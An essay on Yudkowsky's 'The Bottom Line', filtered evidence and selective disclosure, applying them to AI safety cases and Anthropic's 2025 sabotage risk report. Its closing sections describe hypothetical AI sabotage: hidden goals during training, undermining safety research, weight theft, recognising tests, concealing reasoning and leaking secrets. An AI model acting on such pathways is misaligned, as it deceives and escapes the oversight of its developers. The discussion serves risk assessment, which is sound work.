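# Yudkowsky's "The Bottom Line" and motivated reasoning in AI safety arguments

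## What "The Bottom Line" argues

"The Bottom Line" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of artificial intelligence. He published it on 28 September 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky claims that a conclusion is only as trustworthy as the process that picked it, and that arguments someone collects afterwards cannot make it more trustworthy. Many people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, know his essays well, and some now apply this one to arguments that an AI system is safe or that a research plan is worth following.

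### The two boxes

"The Bottom Line" describes an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Some signs hint at which one, but none is perfectly reliable. Boxes with diamonds carry a blue stamp more often than empty boxes do, and the narrator suspects that no shiny box ever holds a diamond. A clever arguer offers to argue for the box of whichever owner bids more, and the owner of B outbids the owner of A. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills in the lines above: B has a blue stamp, A is shiny, and B is lighter than A. The arguer leaves out any sign that favours A.

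A curious inquirer instead starts with the evidence. She lists the signs of both boxes, applies what she knows and the laws of probability, and only then writes on the bottom line that she assigns 85% probability to box B. Her conclusion sounds much like the arguer's, but it has a different cause. Different signs would have led her to a different number, but they would not have changed the arguer's sentence, which depended only on the bids.

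The essay is fourth in the Read the Sequences web edition of *Against Rationalization*, a group of Yudkowsky's essays on how people defend what they already believe. Two days after publishing it, he restated the contrast between the inquirer and the arguer in *Rationalization*. The inquirer reasons forward from evidence to a conclusion she does not yet know, while the arguer reasons backward from a known conclusion to the evidence he will present. Yudkowsky ties this to a rule of probability that a reasoner's estimate before looking at the evidence must equal the average of the estimates she expects to end up with. An inquirer who starts at 50% might expect to finish at 85% half the time and at 15% the other half. If she already knew she would finish at 85%, her estimate should be 85% now. When an interviewer later asked him for the key principles of better thinking, Yudkowsky picked the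 difference between rationality and rationalization as the most important single concept.

Psychologists use a related term, motivated reasoning, for the mostly unconscious tendency to reason towards comfortable or useful conclusions. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gathered the evidence that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, keep her definition and her distinction between accuracy goals (wanting to be right, whatever the answer) and directional goals (wanting a particular answer). They use the term only for cases in which the directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal.

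Rationalization is narrower and means finding arguments for a conclusion that one chose for other reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, add that the original reason must be poor evidence for the conclusion and must bias the search for justifications. They also require the reasoner to sincerely accept, at least weakly and for a while, that the justifications support the belief. The hired arguer is not rationalizing by that definition, because he need not believe anything he writes. Yudkowsky uses the word more broadly, and he uses the hired arguer to show step by step what usually happens inside one person's head without that person noticing.

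### The argument, premise by premise

The parable relies on an account of evidence that Yudkowsky had published six days earlier in *What is Evidence?*. There he defined evidence as an event "entangled" (not in the quantum sense) with whatever one wants to know about, meaning that causes link the two so that the event turns out differently when the facts are different. A machine that beeps at winning lottery numbers is useless if it also beeps at losing ones.

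1. The written conclusion is a physical event: ink, in certain shapes, on a sheet of paper.
2. What the ink indicates about the diamond depends on how well it correlates with the contents of the boxes, and the causes that led the arguer to write it settle that correlation at the moment of writing.
3. The lines that the arguer adds later change neither the ink, since the pen is not erasable, nor the contents of the boxes.
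4. If the ink and the boxes both stay as they are, the correlation between them stays as it is too.

It follows that the later lines cannot make that conclusion more reliable.

To give "correlation" a precise meaning, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine many worlds, which could be Everett branches (the parallel histories in one interpretation of quantum mechanics) or the distant duplicates of our surroundings described by the physicist Max Tegmark. Suppose there are 1,000 such worlds, with the diamond in box A in half of them and in box B in the other half. If the arguers write "B" as their conclusion in 500 worlds, and box B holds the diamond in 300 of those, the conclusion "B" is right 60% of the time. It is still right in 300 of those 500 worlds if every arguer then adds twenty superb lines of argument above it.

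Yudkowsky remarks that it helps to be illiterate here. People asked to name the colour of the word "green" printed in red often say "green", and a buyer who can read is apt to similarly mistake what the sentence means for what the ink indicates.

The argument applies only to the conclusion the arguer wrote at the bottom of the sheet. A buyer who hears the arguer's case has yet to reach her own conclusion, and she may reasonably take the blue stamp into account, since it really is on box B.

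### How much a hired conclusion weighs

A hired arguer's conclusion can have some value as evidence, because the bid that bought it can carry information about the diamond. Yudkowsky leaves open how much information the bid carries. A few lines later, though, he writes that the arguer's handwriting is evidence only of who paid the higher bid, and a reader can easily conclude that a hired conclusion has no value as evidence. The blogger dkl9 (2023) reads the essay that way and objects to it in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*.

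The tool for measuring this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Under the odds rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), one multiplies the odds of the claim before the observation by this ratio to get the odds afterwards. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Let the claim be that box B holds the diamond, and let the observation be that the arguer wrote "B". For a buyer who starts at 50%, some invented bidding patterns give these results:

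| Who tends to win the bidding | Chance of "B" if B holds the diamond | Chance of "B" if A holds it | Likelihood ratio | Buyer's new probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either owner, regardless of contents | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| The owner of B, who is far richer | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| The diamond's owner, 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| The empty box's owner, 60% of the time | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 40% |

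The first two patterns fit owners who cannot read the signs themselves. Their bids are unrelated to the contents, so the ratio is 1 and the buyer stays at 50%. The written conclusion is evidence only of the owners' money and bidding habits. In the third pattern, the owners know something about the contents. Yudkowsky suggests that owners who believe a better case exists for their box may be readier to hire an advocate. If that lets the diamond's owner outbid the other 60% of the time, the ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, and the buyer moves to 60%. Yudkowsky also mentions the opposite possibility, that owners who fear their box is deficient bid higher. In that case, a conclusion favoring a box should lower the buyer's estimate that it holds the diamond.

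A hired conclusion therefore has "no evidential weight" only in the special case where its likelihood ratio is 1. If the ratio starts at 1.5, the argument implies that the arguer cannot raise it by writing well. By comparison, a curious inquirer who goes from 50% to 85% has found signs with a combined ratio of about 5.7, which would have been different if the boxes had looked different.

### The squealing brakes

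In the last part of the essay, Yudkowsky turns from the buyer to the reader's own decisions. Suppose your car makes a metallic squeal when you brake, and you look for reasons why it might not need fixing because you don't want to pay for new brakes. Yudkowsky says the rule that produced your decision was "Never repair anything expensive", and that this rule determines what share of your counterparts across many worlds survive. The reasons you found afterwards don't change that share, because you would have kept driving without them.

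Suppose 1,000 drivers hear the squeal, and in 300 of the cars the brakes are about to fail. If all the drivers follow the rule, 300 people drive on with failing brakes, however good their excuses are. If they all go instead to a mechanic who catches nine failures in ten, and they act on the verdict, the number falls to 30, because the inspection now determines whether they repair the brakes.

Yudkowsky allows that the rule may be a good one. A driver whose brakes squeal because of harmless surface rust, for example, loses nothing by ignoring the noise. The essay argues that a conclusion's reliability depends on the rule that selected it, but gives no ground for thinking a conclusion is false because someone chose it for a poor reason.

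One commenter on the essay extended its idea from reasoning to conduct, writing that a person's effectiveness depends on whichever algorithm actually causes their actions. Another objected that "effectiveness as a person" needs defining, since a bias can help a person socially. The first commenter replied that bias was irrelevant to the remark and that, however one defines effectiveness, a person's actions come from the algorithm that caused them, not the one the person professes to follow.

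### The closing warning

Yudkowsky ends the essay by saying that he intends it as a caution for one's own thinking, not as a "Fully General Counterargument", his term for an objection that can be raised against any conclusion and so cannot tell true ones from false ones. People who want to keep the beliefs they started with can use "My opponent is a clever arguer" as a clever argument of their own. But a clever arguer's claim can still be true. In Yudkowsky's example, if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

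Yudkowsky had already seen this idea misused. In the essay that opens the sequence, he describes telling an acquaintance how skilled arguers use their intelligence to defend their errors. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer without pointing to a single flaw in what he had said. Schwitzgebel and Ellis likewise observe, from within philosophy, that quickly assuming other people are rationalizing can be one's own rationalization for dismissing them.

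The warning also follows from the argument. Showing that an opponent fixed the conclusion in advance may reduce the likelihood ratio of their argument to 1, which leaves the listener with whatever the other evidence supports, not with the opposite conclusion. Someone who looks for hidden motives only behind unwelcome claims is also following a rule, roughly "keep what I already believe", which leads to the same conclusion whatever the facts are.

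It is still legitimate to ask how someone reached a conclusion. In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that a reader of someone else's article needs to know whether the author chose evidence selectively. One commenter suggested considering the author's past accuracy and any incentive to be biased, and spot-checking what the author left out, but added that spot checks can mislead when the checker relies on a biased source.

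### Does everyone start from a conclusion?

In April 2012, a user called gRR criticized the essay in *Against the Bottom Line*, a post on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias. gRR understood Yudkowsky to be telling rationalists never to begin with a conclusion, and thought this psychologically impossible. In gRR's account, an intuitive process that is closed to introspection first produces a conclusion. gRR then looks for a chain of reasoning that supports it, checks that reasoning, and repairs or discards whatever is defective. According to gRR, bias does harm during the check, when someone stops too early, or finds a fault and looks for a better argument for the favoured side while leaving the alternatives as straw men.

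The reply that persuaded gRR was that a conclusion one is willing to drop is not yet the bottom line. If a person explores the arguments on both sides and sometimes rejects the initial candidate, the bottom line is the conclusion they finally act on. Another participant described facing a hard choice, picking an option almost at random, and spending hours defending it in imagination against family, friends and colleagues, then switching because it was too difficult to defend. A further comment gave a numerical example, in which writing "50%" at the bottom of the sheet first and correcting it as each sign comes in gives the same answer as writing the figure last. The order is harmless as long as the reasoner can still change the figure and treats all the evidence fairly.

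gRR conceded, but went on to complain that this reading throws away what the essay literally says. There is something in the complaint. Yudkowsky's inquirer does write her conclusion last, and several people in the thread agreed that the wording invites gRR's interpretation. The reply also has a price. If the bottom line is by definition whatever the whole process finally delivers, then it is close to a truism that its reliability is the reliability of the process. What remains open is a matter of fact: how readily does a given person give up a conclusion that they would like to keep?

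Kunda's review suggests that most human reasoning falls between that of the inquirer and that of the arguer, whose conclusion is written in pen and cannot be erased. People try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find the evidence for it. Strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they do not want. But their wishes influence which memories and rules they recall, without their noticing, and they might even be able to justify the opposite conclusion on another occasion.

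Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two questions to help identify rationalization in a particular case. If these justifications had not been available, would you have stayed about as confident, either by finding others or by giving up the attempt to justify yourself? Without your preference, would you have judged the justifications too weak to support that confidence? A yes to the first suggests that the bottom line was written before the justifications were found. Schwitzgebel and Ellis present the questions as diagnostic aids, not as a definition, because even a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds a good argument.

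### The half-revised conclusion

One commenter complicated the essay's two-way contrast by describing a conclusion written in pencil, which can still be revised. Someone starts with a preferred value of 65, when unbiased work would have led to 45. The preference biases the work without controlling it, and the person ends up at 55, which is wrong but less wrong than 65.

The third premise fails here because the lines above the conclusion did change the conclusion. The principle still holds, since those lines are now part of the process that chose the conclusion, and the conclusion deserves credit for whatever they contributed. But reasoners no longer divide neatly into two kinds. A figure of 55 depends partly on the evidence and partly on the wish, and someone who sees only the finished page cannot tell how much it depends on each.

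The commenter said that successive rounds of weakly biased work can nearly eliminate the original error, sometimes over many years, as often happens in science and philosophy. On the commenter's numbers, this works if each round starts from the last result and closes half of the remaining gap, so that the figure moves from 65 to 55, 50, 47.5, and so on towards 45. It fails if the wish stays as strong as it was in the first round. Someone who starts from the preferred 65 each time and lets the evidence pull the figure halfway to 45 will always arrive at 55.

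## What a reader can learn from a one-sided argument

A buyer who has only the clever arguer's finished page learns that he asserts box B holds the diamond, that certain facts are true (B has a blue stamp), and that he chose to tell her these facts. The bidding for his services decided which box he argued for, so his assertion is only as informative as the outcome of that bidding. How much the blue stamp should change her belief depends on how he came to mention it. If she takes every fact at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes, but ignoring his facts because he chose them would throw away useful evidence.

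Yudkowsky (2007) took up this problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, published a day after the parable. Filtered evidence consists of true facts that someone has selected because they support one side. Yudkowsky's rule is that a reader should update on the fact itself and also on how likely a speaker who selects this way was to report it.

One of Yudkowsky's illustrations is the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. Money lies behind one of three doors, a contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. Her best choice now depends on how the host decides which door to open, even though she sees the same empty door in every case. If he always opens an empty door that she did not pick, she should switch to door 3. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when she has already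 picked the right one, she should stay with door 1.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also describes a coin that is equally likely to have a two-to-one bias towards heads or towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favors heads could then be almost anything. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing them, the chance is 89%. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 6%.

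In symbols, for a buyer deciding between the boxes:

posterior odds of B = prior odds of B × P(report | B, selection rule) / P(report | A, selection rule)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio of the report. The selection rule is how the arguer chooses which of the signs he has seen to mention. Both the numerator and the denominator depend on this rule, so the buyer needs some idea of it to calculate the ratio.

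### Five signs

Suppose there are five independent signs, each of which points to the box with the diamond with probability 0.7, and the buyer starts at even odds. The arguer reports every sign that points to box B and hides the rest. A naive buyer multiplies the odds that the diamond is in B by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, for each sign the arguer reports. An informed buyer, who knows that there are five signs and how the arguer selects them, also divides the odds by 2.33 for each sign the arguer leaves out, because it must point to box A.

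| Signs reported for B | Naive reader's probability for B | Informed reader's probability for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 70% | 7% |
| 2 | 84% | 30% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% |
| 4 | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

Two reported signs move the readers in opposite directions. The naive reader can never end below 50%, and her average over all possible combinations of signs is 84%, although B holds the diamond only half the time. The informed reader's average is 50%, which is where she started, as it must be for anyone who reasons correctly.

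The buyer's estimate also changes while the arguer is talking. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky said it rises with each point and then drops sharply at the word "Therefore", when she learns that no more points are coming. With five signs, her estimate goes from 50% to 55% after the first, 67% after the second and 84% after the third, then falls to 70% if he stops there. Another commenter imagined lightning killing the arguer just after he announced his conclusion, and said the estimate should stay at almost exactly one half. Similarly, if someone interrupts the arguer after two signs, her estimate stays at 67%, but if he stops at two because he has run out, it falls to 30%.

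Many arguers have room for only a few points. Suppose this one always reports just two favourable signs, picked at random, whenever he has at least two. From his report, the buyer learns only that at least two signs point to B. With five signs available, that happens 97% of the time if B holds the diamond and 47% of the time if A does, so her probability for B rises from 50% to 67%. With ten signs, it rises only to 54%. With twenty, it stays at about 50%, because he can almost always find two favourable signs wherever the diamond is. Both signs he reports are true, and either would favour B if she had come across it herself, but they are almost no evidence for B when he has selected them from twenty.

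The pool weakens his evidence in this way only when it is large compared with the number of signs he shows. If an arguer reported every favourable sign out of twenty, a reader who knew he had done so would learn a great deal, since she could count the ones he left out.

One objection to treating a one-sided case as worth nothing, raised by dkl9, is that convincing cases for false claims are hard to build. The objection is right where favourable facts are scarce, so it also depends on the size of the pool. With five signs, the arguer can find at least three in his favour 84% of the time if B holds the diamond and 16% of the time if it does not. With twenty, he can find at least three 96% of the time even when B is empty.

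Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested whether people allow for how much evidence a sender had to choose from. They had 414 students play a game in which a sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, looked at some balls drawn from it, and showed a limited number of them to a receiver. The receiver guessed the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. When the sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, the average guess was 0.82, which matches those proportions. When the sender had drawn 50 balls, could show only one, and showed an A, the average guess was 0.64.

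That change is in the right direction but too small. A sender with 50 balls has at least one A more than 99% of the time with either urn, so if all senders showed their best ball, a careful reader who saw an A would guess about 0.50. A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, held back good balls when the urn was yellow, which made an A somewhat stronger evidence. Even allowing for them, receivers in this version guessed about ten points too high on average.

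In theory, if the number of balls shown stays fixed, the amount a receiver can learn falls towards zero as the pool grows, though it can rise first. When senders could show three balls, the predicted correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess rose from 0.69 with a pool of three to 0.84 with a pool of ten, then fell to 0.22 with a pool of fifty. A larger pool makes it easier for a sender with a yellow urn to find good balls. It also makes a poor display more informative, because a sender who shows bad balls despite having ten to choose from probably has the yellow urn.

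### Forcing the arguer to disclose

The informed reader treats every sign the arguer leaves out as a bad one. Economists have found that this kind of suspicion can force an interested party to reveal everything. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) trace the result to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. If sellers each know the quality of their goods and can prove it, the seller with the best goods will do so to avoid being mistaken for someone worse. Buyers then know that a silent seller is second best at most, so the second-best seller also gains by proving quality. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain.

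Unravelling works only if the arguer's statements can be verified, so that he can hide facts but not invent them, and the reader knows what he could have shown. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude that a reader may not need competing advocates if she thinks strategically and is well informed about the subject and the parties' preferences.

In 1985, Dye modelled what happens when the reader does not know whether the arguer has any evidence. Someone with bad news can then stay silent and pass for someone with no news. Suppose the buyer thinks the arguer is equally likely to have examined three signs or all five, and he reports three that favour B. She should then be 80% confident in B. Her uncertainty helps him if he is hiding two bad signs, because she would be only 70% confident if she knew about them, but it hurts him if he examined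 only three, because she would be 93% confident if she knew that. Farina and colleagues note that real readers often do not know how much evidence the arguer had to choose from. Anyone reading an AI developer's account of its own system faces the same difficulty.

People can also fail to draw the right inference from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

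The chance to hide bad results also affects which results occur. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, someone chooses between a project that is certain to yield 4 and a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. If observers expect the safe project and take silence to mean 4, the person does better by secretly switching to the gamble, announcing a 6 and staying silent about a 0. Observers who understand this infer a lower value from silence. When proof of the outcome is available no more than half the time, the only stable result is that the person takes the gamble, even though the safe project yields more on average.

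A reader who cannot find out how large the pool is may still be able to change how the evidence is selected. If the buyer names three signs in advance and the arguer must report them whichever way they point, three signs for B raise her probability for B to the full 93%. Farina and colleagues warn that requiring senders to report particular items can backfire, because the reader sometimes learns less from a smaller pool. In their model, making senders show more items always helps if the reader has enough attention for them. Making senders fill their existing quota would achieve little when the pool is large, because almost all of them already do.

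### Opposing advocates

Courts respond to filtered evidence by hearing a second advocate with the opposite bias. In theory, either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court sees all of it. This works perfectly in the five-sign example if one arguer reports every sign for B and the other reports every sign for A. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky rates two clever arguers as almost as good as one curious inquirer, but only because there are two boxes; many real questions have more than two sides.

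Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a more general point from Milgrom and Roberts, that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. If an answer suits none of the parties, there may be no one to argue for it. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between the parties is not generally enough when the reader is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

Opposing advocates also tell a buyer less when space is limited. If each arguer reports only two signs out of twenty, both will nearly always have two to report, and the buyer's estimate returns to about 50%. Unequal access to evidence is another problem. When Ben-Porath and colleagues add a challenger to their model who wants observers to think badly of the project, the best project is chosen only if both sides are equally likely to obtain evidence. Letting the parties attack each other's omissions does not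 always help either. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination without appropriate safeguards makes a court's decisions worse.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that people reason best when they argue with someone who disagrees, because people examine others' reasons more critically than their own. If they are right, a second advocate supplies criticism of the first one's argument as well as the facts it left out.

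Even a bad opposing case can be informative. Yudkowsky writes that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. A commenter objected that creationists' poor arguments do not confirm evolution, and that people should judge the theory by the detail and scope of its predictions. By the formula, though, poor arguments for a position are some evidence against it if the people making them searched hard for better ones and would have reported any they found.

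### Proofs by people who wanted the theorem

A commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* raised mathematical proof as a case that seems to escape the problem. A valid proof is no less correct because the mathematician set out to prove that theorem. The formula gives the same result, because a false theorem has no valid proof, so the probability of seeing one is zero if the theorem is false, whatever the selection rule. An arguer for an empty box can search through twenty signs until he finds two that help him, but no search will turn up a valid proof of a false theorem.

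A reply in the same discussion pointed out that a failed search for a proof is evidence against the theorem. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the mathematician was to find a proof if the theorem is true. Suppose a reader initially gives the theorem a 50% chance of being true and thinks the mathematician would find a proof of a true theorem 80% of the time. A failed search lowers her estimate to 17%. If she thinks the mathematician would succeed only 10% of the time, it lowers her estimate to 47%.

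The exception requires a person or program that can check every step, and it covers only the theorem itself. An arguer can still choose which theorem to prove, and the theorem may depend on assumptions that do not hold in the case the reader cares about. Another participant remarked that proofs are relatively easy to check, but that outside mathematics people can usually start from a conclusion and build a case for it, though doing so makes them less accurate.

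### When the motive stops mattering

Someone who judges a claim only by its origin commits what philosophers call the "genetic fallacy." The arguer's motive can still be relevant, since it affects which points he selects. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (December 2007) is about authority, but it is also a guide to when motive stops being relevant.

Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is night changes nothing, so the sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, experts tend to believe true things because they have seen good arguments for them, so a reader who has the whole argument learns little more from the fact that an expert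 believes it. This holds only if she can follow the argument and it includes everything the expert took into account.

A clever arguer who hides signs doesn't meet that last condition. When he reports three signs out of five, the buyer needs to know his motive, because she can infer from it which way the other two point. Once she has seen all five, the odds are 7 to 3 whether a hired arguer or a curious inquirer drew up the list.

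The buyer may also already know the signs that the arguer left out. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns against ignoring an unwelcome argument because someone filtered it. Someone annoyed by an argument usually knows the subject and has probably heard her own side's best points, so she has no reason to suppose that there are others she hasn't heard. Suppose the buyer had already seen the two signs for A and was at 16%. The arguer's three signs are all new to her, so they count in full and raise her estimate to 70%. If she dismisses them because he was paid to argue, she stays at 16%.

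Readers seldom get a complete argument, however. Yudkowsky accepts that better authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that judging a step may take decades of experience. In the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Robin Hanson objected that people rarely publish a full case outside a few technical fields, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people tend to defer too much to authority when they could partly evaluate the argument themselves. A commenter argued in 2024 that many people make the opposite mistake, overestimating their ability to follow technical arguments and so believing persuasive cranks. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may miss it. The speaker's motives and record are still evidence for a reader who cannot check the steps.

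## Safety cases written towards a fixed conclusion

Developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to write long documents about whether those systems could cause a catastrophe. One model for these documents is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also write them for aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings.

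Someone writing a safety case starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims, and supports each sub-claim with arguments and evidence. In an example by Feakins and colleagues, the top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The next level lists two hazards: the system might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or it might behave well in training while pursuing other goals. For each hazard, the writer argues that the developer controls it during development, at release and afterwards, and cites test results or other data for each stage.

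The writer of a safety case therefore puts down "safe enough" before the evidence, just as the clever arguer in "The Bottom Line" wrote down "box B" before the arguments for it. Engineers noticed this danger long before anyone wrote a safety case for AI. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to look for ways the system could fail.

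The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case had missed the hazard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than thirty years.

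In Yudkowsky's parable, nothing the arguer writes can change which box holds the diamond, but an engineer who cannot support a sub-claim in a safety case can change the system until the sub-claim is true. A conclusion fixed in advance can therefore be a design target. It becomes a bottom line in Yudkowsky's sense when the author would keep it even if the evidence were bad and nobody changed the system.

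### Arguing for safety or reporting the risk

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, expects safety cases to harm the judgement of researchers at AI companies, because the task is to argue that a model is safe. He thinks the harm is greater because the company very likely wouldn't stop if its researchers failed to make a good case, and would press them to make the company look as good as possible. Greenblatt does not cite "The Bottom Line", but his point about stopping matches Yudkowsky's example of the squealing brakes. If a company will release its model however the safety case turns out, the safety case cannot reduce the number of dangerous models the company releases.

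Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report compiles the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, security failures, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It does not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts with no financial tie to the company would review the report, check the company's redactions, and ask for more information. Greenblatt admits that a company could still press whoever writes the report to play down their concerns.

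He also raises an objection to his own proposal: the burden of proof should fall on the developer, and a company that cannot show its model is safe shouldn't go ahead. Evidence will probably be sparse, and companies can hide unwelcome evidence or avoid looking for it. The same lack of evidence would then sound like a reason to pause if the company had to show its model was safe, but like permission to continue if others had to find compelling evidence of danger.

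Greenblatt agrees about who should bear the burden, but doubts that emphasising safety cases would make companies meet it. He expects companies to write bad safety cases, and does not expect this to provoke strong action. He also thinks employees would be less likely to look for evidence of risk. As a compromise, he suggests that developers say openly when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

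Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to AI, expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking among the researchers who write them. Clymer's example is a fault too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur in use. A model might very occasionally turn against people and then pass on whatever argument led it to do so to all its other copies. While trying to rule that out, Clymer came to think that developers may need a mixture of models that do not share the same faults. A researcher who only ran tests might never have thought of the problem. Clymer still prefers risk reports for the near term, because safety cases take more work and are less likely to win political support.

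Feakins and colleagues at the University of York reply that Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases done badly. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe. Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases so far risk this because researchers write them after development and base the argument for a finished model's safety on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument. A proper safety case begins with development and continues to gather evidence of risk until the system is retired.

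This reply answers part of Greenblatt's complaint, because starting early gives a bad finding more chance to change the design. It does less to relieve the pressure on the authors, who still have to defend a claim their employer wants to be true. Starting early might even make them more attached to that claim.

Greenblatt offers no experiment to support his claim about framing, but Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele tested a similar idea in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). They ran field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, so the two sides should hold the same beliefs on average before they learn their assignments. Once debaters knew their side, their beliefs about relevant facts shifted towards it, and they became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments,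 but they persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

If an arbitrary assignment can sway experienced debaters who know it is arbitrary, safety researchers are probably not immune. It is harder to say how large the effect would be for them, because they have far longer to study their subject than debaters do, but they also spend months on one side and work for a company with money at stake. The experiments also do not show how much retitling a "safety case" as a "risk report" would help.

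### The Claude Opus 4 report

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published a report on the model's sabotage risk in October. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman (2025) says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people.

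Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report has features of both a risk assessment and an argument that the risk is low. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write that they chose the name "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that Anthropic had achieved a level set in advance. But in the introduction to the report itself, Anthropic (2025) says it will argue that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of this kind. Bowman later described the report as a 60-page document on why the company thinks the risk is very low.

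Anthropic's Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Its argument begins with three general claims about the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, objected to each of them in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | An objection from METR |
|---|---|---|
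| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Clear errors on tasks that take more than tens of minutes; similar faults in earlier models | With very expensive supporting software, it might manage hour-long tasks reliably |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Poor results on three tests of covert sabotage | Hiding a bad goal may be simple enough to need no written reasoning |
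| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | An audit using well over a dozen methods; monitoring in use | It may recognise tests without giving any sign of it |

Anthropic then goes through nine pathways to harm, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, corrupted training data for later models, theft of the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and manipulation of government decisions. For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the actions would be, then lists the obstacles. Diffuse sabotage of research, for example, needs only simple actions but a great many of them, so the model's apparent lack of stable dangerous goals is strong evidence against that pathway.

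A leak of company secrets needs only one simple action, and Anthropic considers this the pathway it is least able to rule out. In a small test, the model found documents that exposed severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. It leaked nothing in 11 scenarios with ten runs each. If those 110 runs were independent, the result is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with leaks in up to about 2.7% of such situations. Anthropic says its methods cannot decisively rule out rare behaviour of this kind, but it expects a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

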